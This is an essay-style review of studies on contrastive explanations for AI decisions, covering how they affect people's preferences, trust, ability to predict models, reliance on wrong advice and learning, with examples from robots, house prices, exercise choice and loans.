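A contrastive explanation can also disappoint people because it uses a foil they did not have in mind. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn and Alikhani (2025) compared six styles of explanation for decisions such as loan approvals, medical diagnoses and film recommendations. One style gave all the causes, and two compared the person with similar people who had received the same outcome. The other three were contrastive and correspond to the comparisons in the loan example: a hypothetical change to the applicant, another person with the opposite outcome, and the same applicant at an earlier time.

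Contrastive explanations were not the most preferred or the easiest to understand overall. Their value depended on the decision, the person's traits and decision-making style, and how much mental effort the explanation took. Participants read scenarios and gave ratings, so the study measures how people perceive explanations, not what they can do with them.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, found that preferences varied even between scenarios involving the same machine. BDI agents are programs that choose actions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, which makes their reasons easy to list. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts:

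- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had a card.
- A colleague's card was available.
- Ann, whose office also has coffee, was out.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop.

To explain why an agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, it is enough to say that the agent had a card and preferred to use it. Winikoff generated 1,000 random plans to measure how much shorter contrastive explanations generally are than full ones. The typical contrastive explanation stopped getting longer once full explanations had more than about ten parts, so the difference in length grew with the complexity of the plan.

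Winikoff then showed 104 people three scenarios with a pancake-making robot and three with a search-and-rescue drone. People significantly preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full explanation in two others, and had no significant preference in the last two. If they simply wanted shorter explanations, they should have preferred the contrastive ones in all six. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation compared this with tossing the pancake in the air, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that people had not been thinking about tossing it. Someone who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake now, rather than waiting, would have needed to know that it was ready.

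### Trust, with and without an explanation

Winikoff also asked participants about trust, after randomly assigning them to see full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. On a scale from 1 to 5, median trust with contrastive explanations was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone. Trust was significantly lower with full explanations, at about 3 for both. With no explanation, it was 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone, which did not differ significantly from either of the other groups.

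In two scenarios, people who saw a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who saw none. Winikoff speculates that long or complicated explanations reduce confidence. He also cites a study by Frank Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations.

Contrastive explanations therefore did better than full ones, but the study does not show that they did better than no explanation. With about 35 people in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Participants trusted the systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones, but rated the quality of the two about equally.

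Higher trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. Winikoff counts higher trust as a success because he considers these systems trustworthy. A short explanation might raise trust in a faulty robot just as much, and a long one might lower it by including more reasons that people can dispute. We couldn't tell from either effect whether people understood the robot.

### Can people predict the model?

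A more objective test of understanding is to ask people what the model would do in a new case. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) included this test in a study of house prices. They randomly assigned 236 people to receive feature importance scores, a counterfactual with a single value for each change, a counterfactual with a range of values, or no explanation.

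A range leaves less guesswork than a single value. For example, a bank could tell a loan applicant the range of balances that would be enough, instead of telling her that $14,000 would be.

Participants first estimated the true prices of houses while looking at the AI's predictions and the explanations. They then saw only the features of new houses and estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction. Finally, they chose for each house whether to leave the estimate to the AI or make it themselves.

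| Task | Importance scores | Single-value counterfactuals | Ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the price with the AI's help | No significant effect | No significant effect | Smaller errors |
| Predict the AI's output | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Choose between the AI and oneself | No significant effect | No significant effect | Chose the AI more often |

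The study by Röber and colleagues gives no good evidence that any kind of counterfactual beats attribution, although they conclude that counterfactuals with ranges are clearly superior. In the first task, the estimated reduction in error compared with no explanation was 0.164 for ranges, 0.123 for counterfactuals with single values and 0.097 for importance scores, on the scale of their statistical model. Only the reduction for ranges differed significantly from zero, but the three reductions did not differ significantly from each other.

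It is also doubtful that the first task measures understanding. Participants could see the AI's prediction, and the AI was generally more accurate than they were, so they could reduce their errors just by staying closer to its prediction. Participants who saw ranges also relied on the AI more later, which fits this interpretation. Predicting the AI's output is a better test, and no explanation helped with it. The extra reliance on the AI disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

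Earlier results were mixed too. Röber and colleagues list several studies in which single-value counterfactuals improved people's performance and others, including van der Waa and colleagues (2021), in which they did not. They cite Warren and colleagues (2022) in both groups. A study can belong to both if it finds a benefit on one measure, or against one alternative, but not on another. However, they report that people fairly consistently say counterfactuals are useful and satisfying.

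Contrastive explanations might help with some questions and not others. In a study of self-driving cars that Winikoff describes, Daniel Omeiza and colleagues found no significant difference in understanding between people who received contrastive explanations and people who received ordinary answers to "why?" questions. But the contrastive group was better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or a near miss. Accountability often depends on what someone should have done instead, so comparing the action with an alternative is likely to help.

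### Decisions made with an AI's help

Many people use AI advice to make good decisions and don't need to predict what the model will do. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and not very active, and she wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Many people would choose resistance training for her, but the AI recommends pilates.

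The ordinary explanation listed the ways pilates suited Natalie's fitness, goals and preferences. The contrastive explanation was that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates is better for flexibility. The researchers produced it by training one model on an expert's choices and another on ordinary people's. They used the second model to find the foil, the mistake people were most likely to make.

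Both models scored exercises by adding up weighted features. To find the relevant differences, the method used the expert's weights and subtracted each feature's contribution to the foil's score from its contribution to the recommended exercise's score. A language model then wrote the contrastive explanation. The ordinary explanation was also in prose and contained no scores, so the experiment compares two texts and does not test SHAP or LIME.

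Each of the 628 participants made 14 decisions in one of five conditions. The AI was right in 10 of the 14, so people who always followed it would have been right 71% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between people given ordinary explanations (58%) and those given contrastive ones (56%). Without the AI, they were right 31% of the time.

Contrastive explanations did not protect people from bad advice either. When the AI was wrong, people followed it 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. In those cases, both options in the contrastive explanation were wrong, so it only gave reasons for choosing one wrong answer over another. Seeing a second option might have encouraged people to think critically if that option had been correct.

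This differs from Lai and colleagues' study of film reviews, where greying out words that people considered irrelevant reduced agreement with a classifier's errors in one comparison. Readers in that study could check the highlighted words against the review. Choosing an exercise also requires knowledge that the description of Natalie does not contain, so participants had less to check the advice against.

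Professionals may know enough to evaluate a contrast, but they often have to do it quickly. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) showed four experienced marine officers a system that steers ships away from collisions. For each proposed manoeuvre, the system displayed the original route and another alternative, and gave the main advantage of its proposal over each. The officers thought this helped them understand the system's objectives and was especially valuable when several ships were involved, but it could also increase their mental workload. The study was too small to show whether the explanations led to better decisions, but it suggests that officers may need contrasts to be available on request.

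### Learning to decide without the AI

In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, contrastive explanations helped most clearly when participants later answered questions without the AI. They answered five questions unaided before the 14 AI-assisted decisions and five more afterwards. The table shows how often they followed the AI when it was wrong and their scores on the last five questions, adjusted for their scores on the first five.

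| Condition | Correct afterwards | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast with a likely mistake | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with the participant's own first answer | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% | 54% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| No AI | 32% | No advice given |

People who saw a contrast with a likely mistake learned significantly more than people who saw ordinary explanations. The effect was fairly small, at 0.35 standard deviations or eight percentage points, which is less than half a question on a five-question test. People who saw ordinary explanations did not learn significantly more than people who had no AI. In earlier work by Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina, people likewise did not learn from recommendations with explanations, even when the explanations contained facts they could have used.

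Explanations that used a random alternative as the contrast led to scores only two points higher than ordinary explanations did, so contrast alone may not have been what helped. Using a likely mistake worked better than using a random alternative, but the difference was only marginally significant. The most plausible interpretation is that people benefit when an explanation corrects a mistake they would have made. This fits the advice to build explanations around the foil a person has in mind, and it suggests that a system can sometimes guess the foil well enough without asking. A single model of the average person was enough here, although the researchers think a model of each individual might work better.

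When the explanation compared the recommendation with the participant's own first answer, scores were not significantly different from those for ordinary explanations or for predicted mistakes, although this comparison should have been even better targeted because it required no guess. Part of the reason may be that a correct first answer reveals no mistake to fix.

The researchers excluded people who were right less than 20% of the time, but only from the groups that had the AI. This probably made those groups look better than the group without it. It matters less for comparing kinds of explanation, because the rule applied to every explanation group. The final test came immediately after the assisted decisions, so the benefit may not last.

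People who were more willing to consider evidence against their own views learned more from contrasts with likely mistakes. They scored 52% afterwards, compared with 42% for people who were less willing. Readers have to weigh two options to use a contrastive explanation, and some may only look for the answer.

### Why people can prefer an explanation that helps them less

Buçinca and colleagues' participants were poor judges of what helped them. Among those who had the AI, how much people learned was unrelated to how competent they felt, and those who enjoyed the task more tended to learn very slightly less (a correlation of −0.09). People who followed more of the AI's wrong advice tended to feel more trust in it and connection to it (a correlation of 0.22). A company that chose its explanations by customer satisfaction could therefore encourage people to rely on the AI's mistakes.

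The timing of the contrast had a similar effect. People who had to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation did not learn significantly less than people who saw a predicted mistake immediately. But they felt less competent, less free in their choices and less connected to the AI, presumably because being corrected is less pleasant than reading about a mistake that "many people" make.

People may sometimes dislike useful explanations because they take more effort, as the marine officers' workload suggests, but participants in the exercise study found all the conditions about equally demanding.

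A better account may be that people usually rate explanations without finding out whether they work. The refused loan applicant can judge whether the bank's answer is clear, addresses her question and fits her existing beliefs, but the bank doesn't let her try other applications to check whether the answer describes the model correctly or would help her predict another decision.

An explanation can be correct and fully answer a person's question, yet may not help her predict the model's other decisions. Suppose a loan applicant asks why the bank accepted her colleague, who earns the same, and learns that the colleague has never missed a payment and has borrowed from the bank before. If she takes this as the whole rule, she will expect the bank to refuse everyone who has missed a payment or is new to it. This prediction is right for only 59% of the population, because the bank accepts people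 with higher incomes whatever their record.

Now suppose the bank tells her only that a higher income would have got her the loan, and she concludes that income decides everything. She will be correct for 91% of the population, since the only exceptions are people who have low incomes but neither of the other problems. Attribution scores, which give most of the credit to income, would probably lead her to much the same conclusion. The contrast with her colleague answers her question better, but it is a worse summary of the model because it leaves out what the two of them share. An experiment in which she chose the explanation she preferred could easily give the opposite result from one in which she predicted the next ten decisions.
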